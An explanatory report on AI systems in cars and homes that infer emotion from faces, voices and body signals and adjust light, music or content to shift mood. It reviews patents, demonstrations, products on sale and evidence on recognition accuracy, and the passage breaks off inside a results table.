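# Home and car AI that senses emotion and steers mood

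## How a home or car can read and shift mood

Some cars and home systems estimate how a person feels and then change the music, the light or something else nearby to alter that feeling. They combine affect sensing, which means inferring emotion or mood from a face, a voice, body signals or behaviour, with mood steering, which means changing a person's surroundings or content to change how they feel, though a system can do either one alone.

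For example, a driver heading home in the evening might brake hard and swear when a van cuts in. A camera near the steering wheel records the driver's lowered brows and tight jaw, and a microphone picks up a loud, fast voice. Software scores this as probable anger. Over the next minute, it fades the cabin lighting from white to dim amber and switches to slower music.

A car that tries to calm a driver who seems angry uses five parts. The *sensors* are the camera and microphone. The *inference* is the step from pixels and sound to "probably angry", and it is a guess, since a driver squinting into a low sun can lower their brows in much the same way. The *target state* is the feeling the system is meant to bring about, here something like calm. The *choice of action* is the rule or model that picks slower music over, say, a spoken remark. The *actuator* is whatever carries out that choice: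 lamps, loudspeakers, a scent dispenser, the heating, a massaging seat, a synthetic voice, or a screen that shows different content.

The target state is easy to overlook because no piece of hardware corresponds to it. In this example, someone other than the driver chose calm as the target.

### What the software has to estimate

The driver's anger is an emotion, a short-lived feeling about something, in this case the van. If the driver had instead been irritable since lunch, at nothing in particular, that would be a mood, which lasts longer, is more diffuse and need not be about anything. In *Distinctions between emotion and mood*, Beedie, Terry and Lane asked 106 non-academics how the two differ and compared their answers with 65 academic works. The non-academics most often cited cause (65%), then duration (40%). The academics most often cited duration (62%), then whether the feeling is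 about something (41%).

A scowl looks the same whether it comes from an emotion or a mood, but the remedies differ. *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion* (2026), a review concerned mainly with athletes, surgeons and others who perform under pressure, proposes that a surge of feeling tied to an event calls for something quick and specific, such as redirecting attention, while a mood that comes from fatigue calls for recovery or a lighter load. The review does not test this proposal, but the idea extends easily to drivers. Slow music might ease a driver's anger at a van, but slow music and dim light could make matters worse for a driver who is irritable from lack of sleep.

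Designers have two common ways of describing a feeling to a computer. In *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality*, Lin, Jing and colleagues (2026) contrast a list of separate emotions (fear, anger, joy, sadness, disgust, surprise) with a continuous space that has two axes, valence and arousal. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm the person is.

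Much of the standing of the two axes comes from the work of the psychologist James Russell. For *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980), he had 36 students sort 28 feeling words into eight categories, such as excitement, distress and sleepiness, and then arrange the categories around a circle so that opposites faced each other. The sorting gave each word an angle, with 0° for pure pleasure and 90° for pure arousal. Happy was at 7.8°, excited at 48.6°, tense at 92.8°, sad at 207.5° and calm at 316.2°. In Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016), Russell recalled first sketching the circle, which is now applied to rooms and car cabins, while trying to make sense of the "emotional impact of places".

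A feeling at angle θ and strength *r* becomes a point by ordinary trigonometry:

valence = *r* cos θ, arousal = *r* sin θ

Weak feelings lie near the centre of the valence-arousal circle and strong ones near the rim. At full strength (*r* = 1), tense sits at about (−0.05, 1.00) and calm at (0.72, −0.69), so going from tense to calm means raising valence by 0.77 and lowering arousal by 1.69. Going from sad (−0.89, −0.46) to happy (0.99, 0.14) means raising both. "Improve the mood" is therefore an incomplete instruction, because a playlist that suits a tense driver would lower a sad driver's arousal when it needs to rise.

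The map also obscures some differences between emotions. Anger and fear sit close together because both are unpleasant and activated, although an angry driver and a frightened one may need quite different help. The angles describe how people sort emotion words. When Russell analyzed 343 students' reports of how they actually felt that day, he found a similar circle, but two dimensions accounted for only 45.8% of the variation, and anger emerged as a separate factor in a finer analysis.

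### Open and closed loops

An open loop acts on mood without measuring the result. A lamp that turns amber at nine every evening is an open loop, and so is a car that classifies the driver as angry once, starts a slow playlist and never checks again. A closed loop senses a feeling, acts, senses again and adjusts, as a thermostat does with room temperature. If the driver's voice is still loud after three minutes, a closed-loop car might turn the music off.

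A system that steers mood has to respond to the emotion it senses and then check whether the response worked. *Multimodal Drivers' Emotion Recognition and Safety-Oriented Intervention for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Liu, Mengke and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that feeds a driver's speech and an image of the road to a language model. The model writes a warning about the road, followed by some emotional support, which is a sensible order for safety. But the prototype doesn't check whether the driver feels any different afterwards. The researchers also artificially paired data from two unrelated public collections, one of emotional speech and one of street scenes, and added noise to imitate a car cabin. The prototype therefore shows that the parts work together, but not how a real driver's voice changes with the traffic.

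PAIR, a conversational agent, completes more of the cycle of sensing a mood, trying to shift it and checking the result. In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) had 19 people use it for 14 days, over 1,093 sessions. Its only input is the person's typed or spoken account of an event. From the text, a language model estimates valence, arousal and how far the person feels in control. It then picks one of four strategies: changing the situation, shifting attention, rethinking the event, or working on the bodily response. A shared emotional target sets the pace and pitch of the voice, the ambient colour and the pulse of an avatar, which slows when the target is calmer. After the conversation, the model estimates the person's feelings again. The system keeps a record of errors and outcomes for later sessions, so much of the adjustment happens from one session to the next.

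The model's valence estimates followed the participants' own ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.68 and an average error of 1.2 points on a nine-point scale. For arousal the correlation was only 0.24, and it fell to 0.18 after the conversation. By then the model was also placing people's arousal more than a point too low on average. This bias made people seem calmer than they were in the second reading, which should show whether the action worked.

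People's own ratings moved roughly as expected from the circle. In sessions that began anxious, valence rose by 1.9 points and arousal fell by 0.5. In sessions that began dejected, valence rose by 1.2 and arousal by 0.8. However, Quan and colleagues had no comparison group, and one participant said that writing a problem down already made it feel smaller.

PAIR converts speech to text before estimating anything, so it loses tone of voice, which probably explains part of the trouble with arousal. *The Machine Can Say It but Cannot Hear It* (Argasiński, 2026) gives reason to doubt that body sensors would solve this, although sweat and heartbeat are the usual stand-ins for arousal. Twenty volunteers worked through a virtual-reality disaster scene with six upsetting events, including an explosion and a miscarriage. Felt valence dropped sharply at every event, but self-reported arousal did not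 change. The skin and heart signals responded only to the most startling events, which were not the ones people found most powerful. The sample was small, the sensors were cheap, and the events were meant to upset people, which is the reverse of what a car would attempt. Still, the result suggests that a closed loop could fail by holding heart rate steady while the feeling it was meant to steer changes in some other way.

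### From "alive rooms" to the cabin camera

Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology named the field of affective computing. *Affective Computing* (Picard, 1997) defines it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". The definition in her 1995 technical report of the same title lacks the word "deliberately". In that report, she imagined "alive rooms" that sense feelings and adjust lighting, sound and temperature, and a "digital disc jockey" in the car that picks music to suit the driver's mood at the end of the day. A host could also ask the computer for "a peaceful ambience" at a party.

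In the report, Picard took it as obvious that computers, like all media, already influence emotions, but considered it an open question how deliberately and directly they would do so, and for what purpose. Picard also proposed that a machine that infers a person's emotional state should show the person what it has inferred. The driver in the amber cabin was not shown this. The idea came from videophone experiments, where people liked to see the picture of themselves that the other person was getting.

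Very little of this was practical at the time. Picard later told Communications of the ACM that in 1995 there was no real-time computer vision or voice analysis, and that cameras were not yet everywhere.

Safety rules are now bringing driver-facing cameras into cars. Since 7 July 2026, every new car and van in the European Union has had to carry a system that warns a distracted driver, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Manufacturers may choose the technology, Collision Repair Mag's *Eyes On* explains, provided that the warning comes within 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more and within 6 seconds at 20 to 49 km/h. Headlines such as The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* therefore overstate the rule a little, but most such systems do use a camera to track the eyes, gaze and head, according to the fire and rescue association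 CTIF. Once a camera faces the driver, adding an emotion estimate, whether accurate or not, seems much more a software decision than a hardware one.

Language models changed how these systems choose an action. Older systems needed a rule for every case, but a language model can turn a vague request into device settings. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) tested such a system with instructions that included "Change the mood to something that lifts my spirits". Users rated how well the device settings matched their preferences at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0 and 2.2 for two earlier systems. This rating does not measure whether the settings improved anyone's mood.

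Models can also combine the signals. *Closing the Affective Loop* (2026) describes a social robot whose replies and gestures depend on the speaker's words and face. People in a small pilot study preferred it to a version that used only text. Speech has an advantage in a car because the driver's eyes are busy, but *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) notes that natural conversation takes time and that some drivers would rather give a short command.

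### Four things that look alike

The same dashboard can hold several functions that sound similar in a brochure.

| Function | What it senses | What it changes | Who chooses the target state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness detection | Signs of sleepiness | Usually nothing beyond a warning | Nobody; the aim is a driver who stays awake |
| Mood setting from a menu | Nothing | Light, music, scent, temperature | The user |
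| Sensing that only reports | Face, voice, body signals or behaviour | A display of the estimated feeling | Nobody, or the person who looks at the display |
| Sensing that triggers a change | Face, voice, body signals or behaviour | Surroundings or content | The designer, the operator or the user |

Drowsiness detection is the easiest to mistake for emotion sensing, because it may use the same camera. On Russell's circle, sleepy falls at 271.9°, almost at the bottom, where arousal is lowest and valence is neutral. A drowsiness detector therefore estimates whether arousal is low, not whether the driver is content or miserable. The European distraction warning is narrower still, since it concerns where the driver is looking.

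When people choose a mood setting from a menu, they judge their own mood and decide what mood they want. The system is open-loop, meaning it doesn't check the result and correct itself, so the person has to adjust it if the result is wrong. A request such as "a peaceful ambience" falls in the same category, however sophisticated the software that carries it out.

The line between reporting a feeling and changing it is less clear. Lin and colleagues reviewed 82 papers on virtual and augmented reality systems that collect body data, turn it into a picture of an emotion, and show it to the wearer or someone else. Some of these systems use the display as an actuator as well, showing people their own heartbeat or breathing to help them relax.

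Keeping the four apart matters most when someone offers evidence. A camera that reliably detects closing eyelids may not be able to recognise anger. If people in a survey enjoy amber light, it doesn't follow that a face-reading camera should decide when the light comes on.

Whether the system in the evening drive works depends on whether the driver was angry, whether dim light and slow music calm an angry person, and whether acting on a sensor's cue works better than a switch on the dashboard. It also matters whose interests the system serves. A calmer driver is good for the driver and everyone else on the road, but a company could use the same five parts to keep the driver listening or get them to buy something.

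## What companies have patented, shown and sold

For more than ten years, companies have published plans for emotion-sensing cars and speakers, but they have put very few on sale. The evidence comes from patents, demonstration announcements and product pages, and news stories often don't distinguish between them.

A patent shows that someone thought of a use and paid to protect it. In the United States, a number ending in A1 marks a published application, which an examiner may still reject or narrow. A granted patent has passed examination, but its owner doesn't have to build the invention. Spotify (2021) told campaigners in a letter that a decision to patent something does not always reflect an intention to put it in a product.

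A demonstration is stronger evidence than a patent because somebody has to assemble the parts, but the company chooses the setting and the audience. A manufacturer's page about a product on sale is the best evidence that a feature exists. Independent tests are needed to show whether the feature reads emotions correctly.

### Patents for cars

General Motors (GM) has filed a patent application, US20250222937A1, for a car that senses a driver's mood and responds to it. According to *What If Your Car Could Feel Your Mood?*, by the patent-analytics firm GreyB, cameras record the face, microphones pick up tone and pitch, and other sensors measure heart rate, breathing, sweat and brain activity. A trained model classifies the readings as positive (happy, relaxed, calm) or negative (stressed, anxious, irritated). The car then adjusts the lighting, music, temperature, airflow, seat massage or scent,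 or suggests another route.

Sorting feelings into positive and negative captures valence but not arousal, so it can't distinguish a tired driver from an irritated one, even though GreyB lists fatigue among the feelings the system detects. The target state is also vague, because the changes are meant to "either match or improve" the person's mood, and those are very different aims when the mood is bad.

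GreyB reports that the data stay in the vehicle and that the system asks for approval before it changes anything. This fits poorly with GreyB's opening scene, in which the cabin changes around a frustrated driver who hasn't touched a button. Without the approval step, the car adjusts its lights and sound based on the sensor's guess about the driver's mood, and the driver doesn't get to decide first.

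Two older patent documents differ sharply on how much control the driver has. *Method and Apparatus for Vehicular Adaptation to Driver State* (Miloser, 2018), a Ford application, describes a car that estimates an occupant's emotional state and then checks whether anyone has designated a response to it. If no one has, the car does nothing. In the claims, the vehicle stores these responses locally, and one example is a preset piece of audio or video that plays at an unhappy passenger's seat. If the passenger chose the response, this is close to a mood menu in which a sensor makes the selection.

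The other document is a granted patent owned by Harman, a maker of car audio systems. *Driver assistance system* (Hampiholi, Baalu and Chandrashekar, 2020) describes a system that monitors how the driver moves to the music and handles the car, including lane changes, braking and speed. The system treats movement in time with the music as evidence of mood, and a sudden movement unrelated to the music as a command, such as a swipe to raise the volume. It calculates a "user stability index" from the mood evidence and the driving.

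If the index falls below a threshold, the system can turn the music down, reduce the bass or replace fast songs with slower ones. It can also override the driver's request for more volume. If the index stays low after the music changes, the system limits the car's top speed and shows a warning about the driver's stability. If the index recovers, it restores the original sound settings. One version also alerts the driver before it adjusts the music.

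As described, this is a true closed loop, and it aims for steady driving rather than a pleasant feeling. It relies on the claim that long exposure to loud, fast music, such as reggae, hip-hop, heavy metal and rock, can destabilise a driver. The grant of the patent is not evidence for this claim, because patent examiners mainly check whether an invention is new and non-obvious. *System And Method For Setting An Environmental Condition* (Rojas Villanueva, 2016), for the car-parts supplier Continental, also combined mood-dependent light, temperature, sound and scent with a possible speed limit.

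The US patent office published two more GM applications on 16 May 2024. Motor1's *GM Patented an Anti Road-Rage System* describes one for assessing the mental wellbeing of the people in a car and responding with countermeasures, which could include taking over some driving functions. The other sets out a way to calculate a single cabin setting from the emotions of several occupants (General Motors, 2024). Differing emotions are a difficulty for any shared space, since an anxious driver and a bored child can't have separate lighting in a small car.

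A third GM application, published in May 2026, is for a trivia game. According to Tarantas News' *GM Patents Adaptive In-Car Trivia System Powered by Location and Mood*, the game estimates passengers' mood from their tone of voice and changes the type, difficulty or style of the questions. None of these filings shows that GM has installed the invention in a car.

### Exhibits, prototypes and laboratories

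Kia went beyond filing a patent with its Real-time Emotion Adaptive Driving system, or READ. Kia's *CES 2019* (2018) announced that the system, developed with Picard's Affective Computing group at the MIT Media Lab, would appear at the January 2019 consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. Autocar Professional's *Kia to preview host of new technologies at CES 2019* lists facial expression and heart rate among the signals it used. The system also measured the skin's electrical response. Software estimated emotion from these signals and adjusted the cabin to suit.

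Kia presented READ as technology for a future with self-driving cars, and offered visitors 15-minute guided tours. The announcement is evidence of a serious research partnership and an exhibit, but it gives no error rate, no measurement of anyone's mood before and after, and no sale date.

Later in 2019, Jaguar Land Rover (2019) described research on a camera-based system that would respond to stress with calming colours and to weariness with a favourite playlist. A yawning driver would get cooler air, which should help them stay awake, whereas a tired passenger in the back would get dimmer lights, tinted windows and more warmth to help them fall asleep. The sensor reading could be the same for both people, so the target state depends on the designer's assumption about what each of them ought to be doing.

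Carmakers usually buy emotion sensing from specialist companies. Affectiva, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab, paid drivers to install cameras and other sensors in their own cars. According to MIT Technology Review, the kits recorded faces, gestures and tone of voice, trained specialists labelled the recordings with emotions, and neural networks learned from the labels. Drivers felt self-conscious for about a day and a half, then got used to being watched. Affectiva found that anger usually appeared in both the face and a raised voice, while happiness more often appeared in the face alone.

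These recordings are better material than actors' posed expressions, but they support only the sensing half of the system. The data collection did not test Affectiva's idea of playing an angry driver's favourite song.

Smart Eye, a Swedish eye-tracking company, bought Affectiva in 2021. Smart Eye's *Interior Sensing* (2022) described a hypothetical car that works out whether a passenger needs cheering up or calming down. At the 2024 Las Vegas show, Smart Eye presented its Emotion AI Prompt Engine, which passes information about a person's emotional state to a language model so the car's assistant can respond to it. S&P Global's *Emotion in motion* called this a concept. In September 2026, Automotive Interiors World announced another Smart Eye demonstration, of an AI agent that combines information about the person, the vehicle and the surroundings, though carmakers may not enable such technology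 until years after a supplier has it ready.

Antolin, a Spanish maker of car interiors, has a research project called Genius that aims to change light, sound or smell automatically once sensors identify an occupant's state, according to Automotive Interiors World.

*给汽车装上“情绪雷达” 中国团队打造新一代AI座舱* ("Fitting cars with an 'emotion radar': Chinese team builds a new-generation AI cabin"; Du, Li and Jia, 2026) describes a June visit to a Tsinghua University laboratory, where student researchers drove in simulation in an AI-equipped cabin while instruments recorded brain activity, skin response and heart-rate variability. Wu Ruiyi, a researcher at the laboratory, said that a future cabin could adjust the air conditioning, play favourite music and order a coffee on the way to work.

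Du and colleagues report that the laboratory has made a breakthrough in emotional interaction and built the world's first cabin of its kind, but they give no results for judging either claim. The students' recordings are used to study how emotions appear in the body, and the coffee is still only planned.

### Cars on sale

The best-documented production car is the Mercedes-Benz CLA. In its press kit, Mercedes-Benz (2025) wrote that during an active dialogue the voice assistant "recognises emotions and can respond accordingly", but the company didn't explain in its summary of the assistant what those responses are. Three months later, Cerence (2025), which supplies core technology for the assistant, announced that the new generation of the assistant was rolling out first in the CLA.

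T3's *The all-new Mercedes-Benz CLA has AI so smart* describes an assistant that appears on the car's screen as a star, normally blue. The star turns green when the software senses a positive mood, grows more vivid for marked happiness or excitement, and shifts to orange and red for anger or sadness in the driver's voice. According to an undated Mercedes-Benz fact sheet, however, the star's colour matches the ambience style the user selects, which requires no emotion sensing. The star may do both in different display modes.

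In January 2024, Mercedes executive Magnus Östberg told SlashGear (*CES 2024*) that the company's next assistant would detect mood from the voice, or from the face if the customer had enabled that, and then decide whether to make suggestions. Holding back a suggestion from an irritated driver is a modest use of affect sensing, and probably one of the more defensible ones, since a wrong guess would do the driver very little harm.

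Mercedes-Benz sells a car, the CLA, that it says infers emotion and responds in conversation. These documents do not describe the CLA changing the cabin's light, temperature or music in response to an emotion it has sensed, or name a mood the car aims to produce. A red star shows drivers what the software has inferred, much as Picard recommended in 1995, although seeing it might not calm them down.

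NIO, a Chinese maker of electric cars, uses the language of emotion even more freely. NIO's *The History Behind NOMI* uses the name "emotion engine" for the speech software of its dashboard assistant, NOMI. It also describes NOMI's head movements as "driven by emotions", meaning the character's own expressive motion. NIO calls its cabin a "thoughtful emotion companion" that draws on data from the whole cabin and on personal context. None of these descriptions says that NOMI infers how the driver feels. NIO's pages don't show what BYD, XPeng, Li Auto and other Chinese makers sell.

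GM's cars on the road are much simpler than those its patent applications describe. The company is bringing Google's Gemini assistant to about 4 million vehicles in the United States, according to S&P Global's *General Motors to update model year 2022 and newer vehicles in US*. Drivers who opt in can name a mood and ask for music to suit it. In a Fortune essay, GM's product chief, Anderson (2025), promised cars that will, with permission, learn what temperature, music and lighting their owners like. A car can learn those preferences from the settings people choose, without estimating emotion.

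GM measures feelings in a laboratory in Michigan, where test subjects wear sensors that record signs of fear, confusion and stress, according to Nordisk Bil. GM aims to develop a system, due in 2028, that lets drivers take their eyes off the road under certain conditions. Engineers can use such readings to make automated driving less frightening without putting the sensors in the finished car.

None of the documents from GM, Kia, Jaguar Land Rover, Mercedes-Benz or NIO confirms that any car on sale in 2025 or 2026 senses an emotion and then automatically changes the music, light, temperature or scent.

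### Speakers and streaming at home

Amazon's patent *Voice-based determination of physical and emotional characteristics of users* covers a smart speaker that draws several conclusions from one spoken request. In the first claim, the speaker determines that several people are present, that the user has a sore throat and that the user is excited. It tags the voice data with each conclusion and sends the data and tags to a server, which selects audio content whose targeting criteria include all three. In a broader claim, the system scores two pieces of content and plays the one with the higher score.

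"Targeting criteria" is an advertising term. *How do you solve a problem like Alexa?* (Atabey, Schafer and Urquhart, 2023) quotes a passage of the patent that lists audio advertisements as possible content. *Amazon Files for Patent to Detect User Illness and Emotional State* describes an example in which a hungry user coughs while talking to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Alexa suggests a chicken soup recipe and, when the user declines, offers to order cough drops with one-hour delivery.

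In these claims, the speaker uses the user's excitement to help select content, but it has no target emotional state and is not required to change how the user feels. A company can profit from a feeling without changing it, so affect sensing can raise questions about whose interests it serves even without mood steering.

It is unclear how much of this reached Alexa. Neural text-to-speech lets developers give Alexa a happy or disappointed tone. Atabey and colleagues write as though Alexa already used it to capture users' emotions too, but text-to-speech only generates speech and cannot analyse a user's voice. Their best example of emotion sensing in a product Amazon sold is the Halo bracelet, which analysed "energy and positivity" in the wearer's voice and reported the result to the wearer. Amazon discontinued Halo in 2023.

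Alexa's chief scientist, Rohit Prasad, told VentureBeat that the team was starting with frustration, and that it was hard to detect from across a room. At the time, Alexa gave a pre-programmed reply to users who said they felt sad. Frustration is a sensible place to begin because the assistant is often the cause and may be able to correct the mistake that led to it.

Spotify's case is clearer because campaigners asked the company directly. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify’s latest invention monitors your speech, determines your emotional state* describes a patent that Spotify applied for in February 2018 and received in January 2021. The software feeds the intonation, stress and rhythm of a person's speech, along with acoustic measurements, into a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers a sequence of unseen states from measurable data. In the simplest version, the unseen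 state is happy, angry, afraid, sad or neutral. The software can also estimate age, gender and accent, and listen for background sounds such as traffic, birds or other people talking. It combines all this with the person's listening history, then plays a track or displays a recommendation. Spotify's stated reason was that answering questions about one's tastes is tedious.

The digital-rights group Access Now wrote to Spotify on 2 April 2021, objecting to emotional manipulation, constant listening, the inference of gender and the risk to personal data (Access Now, *Dear Spotify*, 2021). Spotify replied on 15 April that it had never used the technology in any product and had no plans to. In May, a coalition of more than 180 musicians and organisations asked Spotify to promise never to use, license, sell or otherwise make money from the technology. Spotify's April letter contains no such promise,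 so the company could still change its plans.

The Amazon and Spotify documents do not show that any home system now on sale senses a person's feeling and is designed to change it. They are too old and too narrow to rule out such a system among today's assistants, televisions and lighting systems.

### Defaults, data and who gains

| System | Signal | Action | On by default? | Processing | Who stands to gain |
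|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM cabin (application) | Face, voice, body signals | Light, music, air, massage, scent | Asks before each change | In the car | Occupants; GM through sales |
| Ford cabin (application) | Vehicle sensors | Preset light, audio or video | Needs a preset response | Responses stored in the car | Occupants; Ford through sales |
| Harman audio (patent) | Body motion, driving | Calmer music, speed limit | Not stated | In the car | Driver, other road users, Harman |
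| Kia READ (demonstration) | Face, heart, skin | Cabin settings | Exhibit only | Not stated | Occupants; Kia through publicity |
| Smart Eye (concept) | Cabin sensors | Assistant's replies | Not stated | Not stated | Occupants, carmakers, Smart Eye |
| Tsinghua cabin (research) | Brain, skin, heart | Planned: air, music, coffee orders | Laboratory only | Not stated | Researchers; later, occupants and sellers |
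| Mercedes CLA (on sale) | Voice; face reading announced as optional | Replies, perhaps the star's colour | Not stated for voice | Cloud-linked; emotion step not stated | Driver; Mercedes-Benz |
| Amazon speaker (patent) | Voice, coughs, room noise | Selected audio, including adverts | Not stated | Server selects content | User, Amazon, advertisers |
| Spotify (patent) | Voice, room noise | Track or recommendation | Unused as of 2021 | Not stated | Listener; Spotify |

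The last column is partly inference because companies describe the benefit to the user at length, but their own benefit often has to be worked out from what they sell.

Most of the documents are more specific about sensors than about default settings or data handling. The CLA's assistant uses services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, so at least some of a conversation leaves the car, but the press kit doesn't specify where the emotion estimate is made. Mercedes-Benz has also announced a partnership with Liquid AI to run more of the assistant inside its cars in North America, without depending on the cloud. NIO told Automotive Interiors World that NOMI does some of its language processing in the car and most of it in the cloud. Processing data in the car limits who else can obtain it, but the car can still act on a wrong estimate of the person's emotion.

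Some of the commercial motives are explicit. VentureBeat suggested that recognising emotion could lead to longer conversations with Alexa, which would suit Amazon whether or not the user wanted to keep talking. GM's 2015 patent application for a navigation system combined detecting annoyance from speech, sweat and heart rate with promotional offers from businesses near the driver's route. Cole (2015), in *General Motors Filed a Patent Application for a Navigation System*, joked that the car would get a driver lost and then offer a cookie at a nearby Arby's. Cole's account doesn't show that annoyance triggers the offers, but a system with both functions would need only one more rule to connect them.

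## Tests of how well machines recognise emotion

Kia exhibited its mood-sensing cabin without giving an error rate. Most published figures come from university tests, where accuracy ranges from 20% to more than 90%. Much of the spread depends on who decided the right answer and whether the software had trained on recordings of the people it was tested on.

To train most recognisers, engineers collect recordings, label each one with an emotion such as "angry", and adjust the software until its output matches the labels. Then they run it on recordings they kept out of training and count the matches. With six equally common labels, blind guessing gets about 17% right. Researchers also report a score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It is high only if the software catches most cases of an emotion (recall) and is usually right when it names that emotion (precision).

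### Who supplies the label

Acted emotions give the most consistent labels. For *InCarEmo*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 25 people to perform scripted conversations in parked cars. If a face or voice didn't fit the intended emotion, the performers recorded the clip again. Three experts then labelled the clips and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Some of that agreement must come from having removed the unclear clips, whereas a system in a real car has to deal with drivers whose expressions are unclear.

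Even professional actors vary in the faces they make to portray the same emotion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. Viewers also read the same face differently when they knew the scenario.

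Observers can label recordings of anyone, but they label what they see. The prompts in *MME-Emotion* (2025), a test for AI models that take in video and sound, tell the model to identify the emotion "displayed" in a clip, which is a different task from working out what the person felt. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025) that researchers have long confused displayed emotion with felt emotion, partly because they have relied on posed faces.

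Observers' labels can also be wrong. *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026), which concerns the emotions people associate with pictures, reports that people sometimes preferred a model's answer to the official label, so the model loses marks for what may be the better answer.

People are the best available source on what they felt, though they can fail to notice a feeling or lack the words for it. No blood test or brain scan can establish what someone felt. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) points out that when researchers report accuracy, they are always measuring agreement with somebody's judgement.

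### Faces

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the common belief that six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) each have a recognisable facial expression. Their review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. For a scowl to reveal anger, people must usually scowl when they are angry and usually not scowl when they aren't.

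Angry people scowl only about 25% of the time, according to Barrett in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019). Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the strength of the emotion averaged 0.31.

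Durán and Fernández-Dols later published a fuller version of their analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). They found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 when they counted only complete expressions and 0.23 when they also counted partial ones. The correlation for intensity was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably come with their predicted faces.

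A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. According to the reply, the link between emotions and the predicted facial signals is up to 50% stronger than a typical social psychology finding, and stronger than 76% of the pooled results published in social and personality psychology.

Both sides can be right about the numbers because they judge them by different standards. A correlation of 0.30 means that one measure accounts for 9% of the variation in the other (0.30² = 0.09). That is a respectable result for a psychologist comparing many people, but it is of very little use to a car judging one driver's emotion from one face.

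There is much less evidence on how often people scowl when they aren't angry. A carmaker would need that figure to predict false alarms, but Barrett and colleagues note that most studies don't report it. They do cite two studies of winning judo fighters, in which only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced the full smile that supposedly marks real happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter felt.

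If people make facial expressions largely for others to see, someone alone in a car has less reason to make them. Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, put 32 people in a moving simulator that behaved like a self-driving car. In its harsher driving style, the car cornered and braked hard while a pedestrian crossed ahead. The riders rated their comfort by turning a knob, and their ratings fell sharply.

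The riders' faces hardly changed. The team could analyse the expressions of 24 riders, and the software classified 15 of them as neutral throughout. It detected happiness in eight of the other nine and surprise in four, with some showing both. Fear was never the dominant expression. The researchers watched the videos and found that the software had classified the visible expressions correctly, so a better camera would probably not have helped.

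The best recent evidence on faces comes from responses averaged across people. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 emotional videos. The average facial response to a video predicted the average feeling it produced very well. But individuals varied a great deal, and many expressions were subtler in Japan. A recogniser trained on American faces could therefore underestimate how strongly a Japanese driver feels.

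### Voices and words

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested whether software whose emotion ratings match those of observers also matches the speaker's own. They trained speech and text models on podcast clips that observers had rated for valence and arousal, then ran them on monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings match exactly and 0 when they don't agree at all.

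For arousal, the speech model scored 0.48 against observers' ratings but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. It had learned to reproduce observers' ratings, which themselves didn't match the speakers' (−0.04), so more training on observers' labels would be unlikely to bring its estimates closer to the speakers' ratings. Tone of voice might therefore help PAIR, the conversational agent that estimated arousal poorly from text, less than one would expect.

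The models predicted valence better, with most scoring around 0.3. Scores rose to 0.8 for the monologues with the most personal significance for the speaker and fell close to zero for the least significant. The language model that made those best predictions also judged the significance, so people need to check the 0.8 figure. The pattern is still plausible, because someone talking about a bereavement reveals more than someone asking for directions.

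The models also did better on a second collection, of acted conversations, scoring 0.53 for arousal and 0.42 for valence against the speakers' own ratings. The speakers had rated themselves after watching their recordings, so they were in much the same position as an observer.

### Body signals

Heart rate and sweating don't identify emotions well, though they are harder to fake than a smile. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies that induced an emotion and measured the involuntary nervous system through signals such as heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and skin conductance. On average, 59.4% of the measures rose. The pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and results for the same emotion often varied considerably between studies. The method of inducing the emotion, such as a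 film or a memory, explained little of that variation.

*Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* summarises Kreibig's earlier review of 134 studies, which is more encouraging. In most of the studies, anger raised heart rate and reduced the variation between beats. This doesn't contradict Siegel and colleagues, since a faster heart rate can be typical of anger without being unique to it. A car that detects a fast pulse still has to rule out fear, excitement and recent exercise.

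Body sensors are better suited to measuring emotion on the two axes of valence and arousal. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, skin conductance and pupil size mostly follow arousal, while heart rate and facial muscle activity follow valence. Even these measurements are not dependable. In Argasiński's virtual-reality study, cheap sweat and heart sensors failed to register the events that people found most powerful.

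### New drivers, new languages and real roads

*MultiMental-IAS* (Gül, Singh and Naik, 2026) compared how well each model recognised drivers' states when tested on people in its training data and on people outside it. In a driving simulator, 23 people went through six states: normal, distracted, alerted, stressed, relaxed and drowsy. Most of these are broader than emotions. The researchers recorded driving behaviour, video, and brain and pulse signals from a headband.

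| Signals used | Accuracy, known drivers | Accuracy, new drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Driving behaviour | 52% | 41% |
| Video | 87% | 31% |
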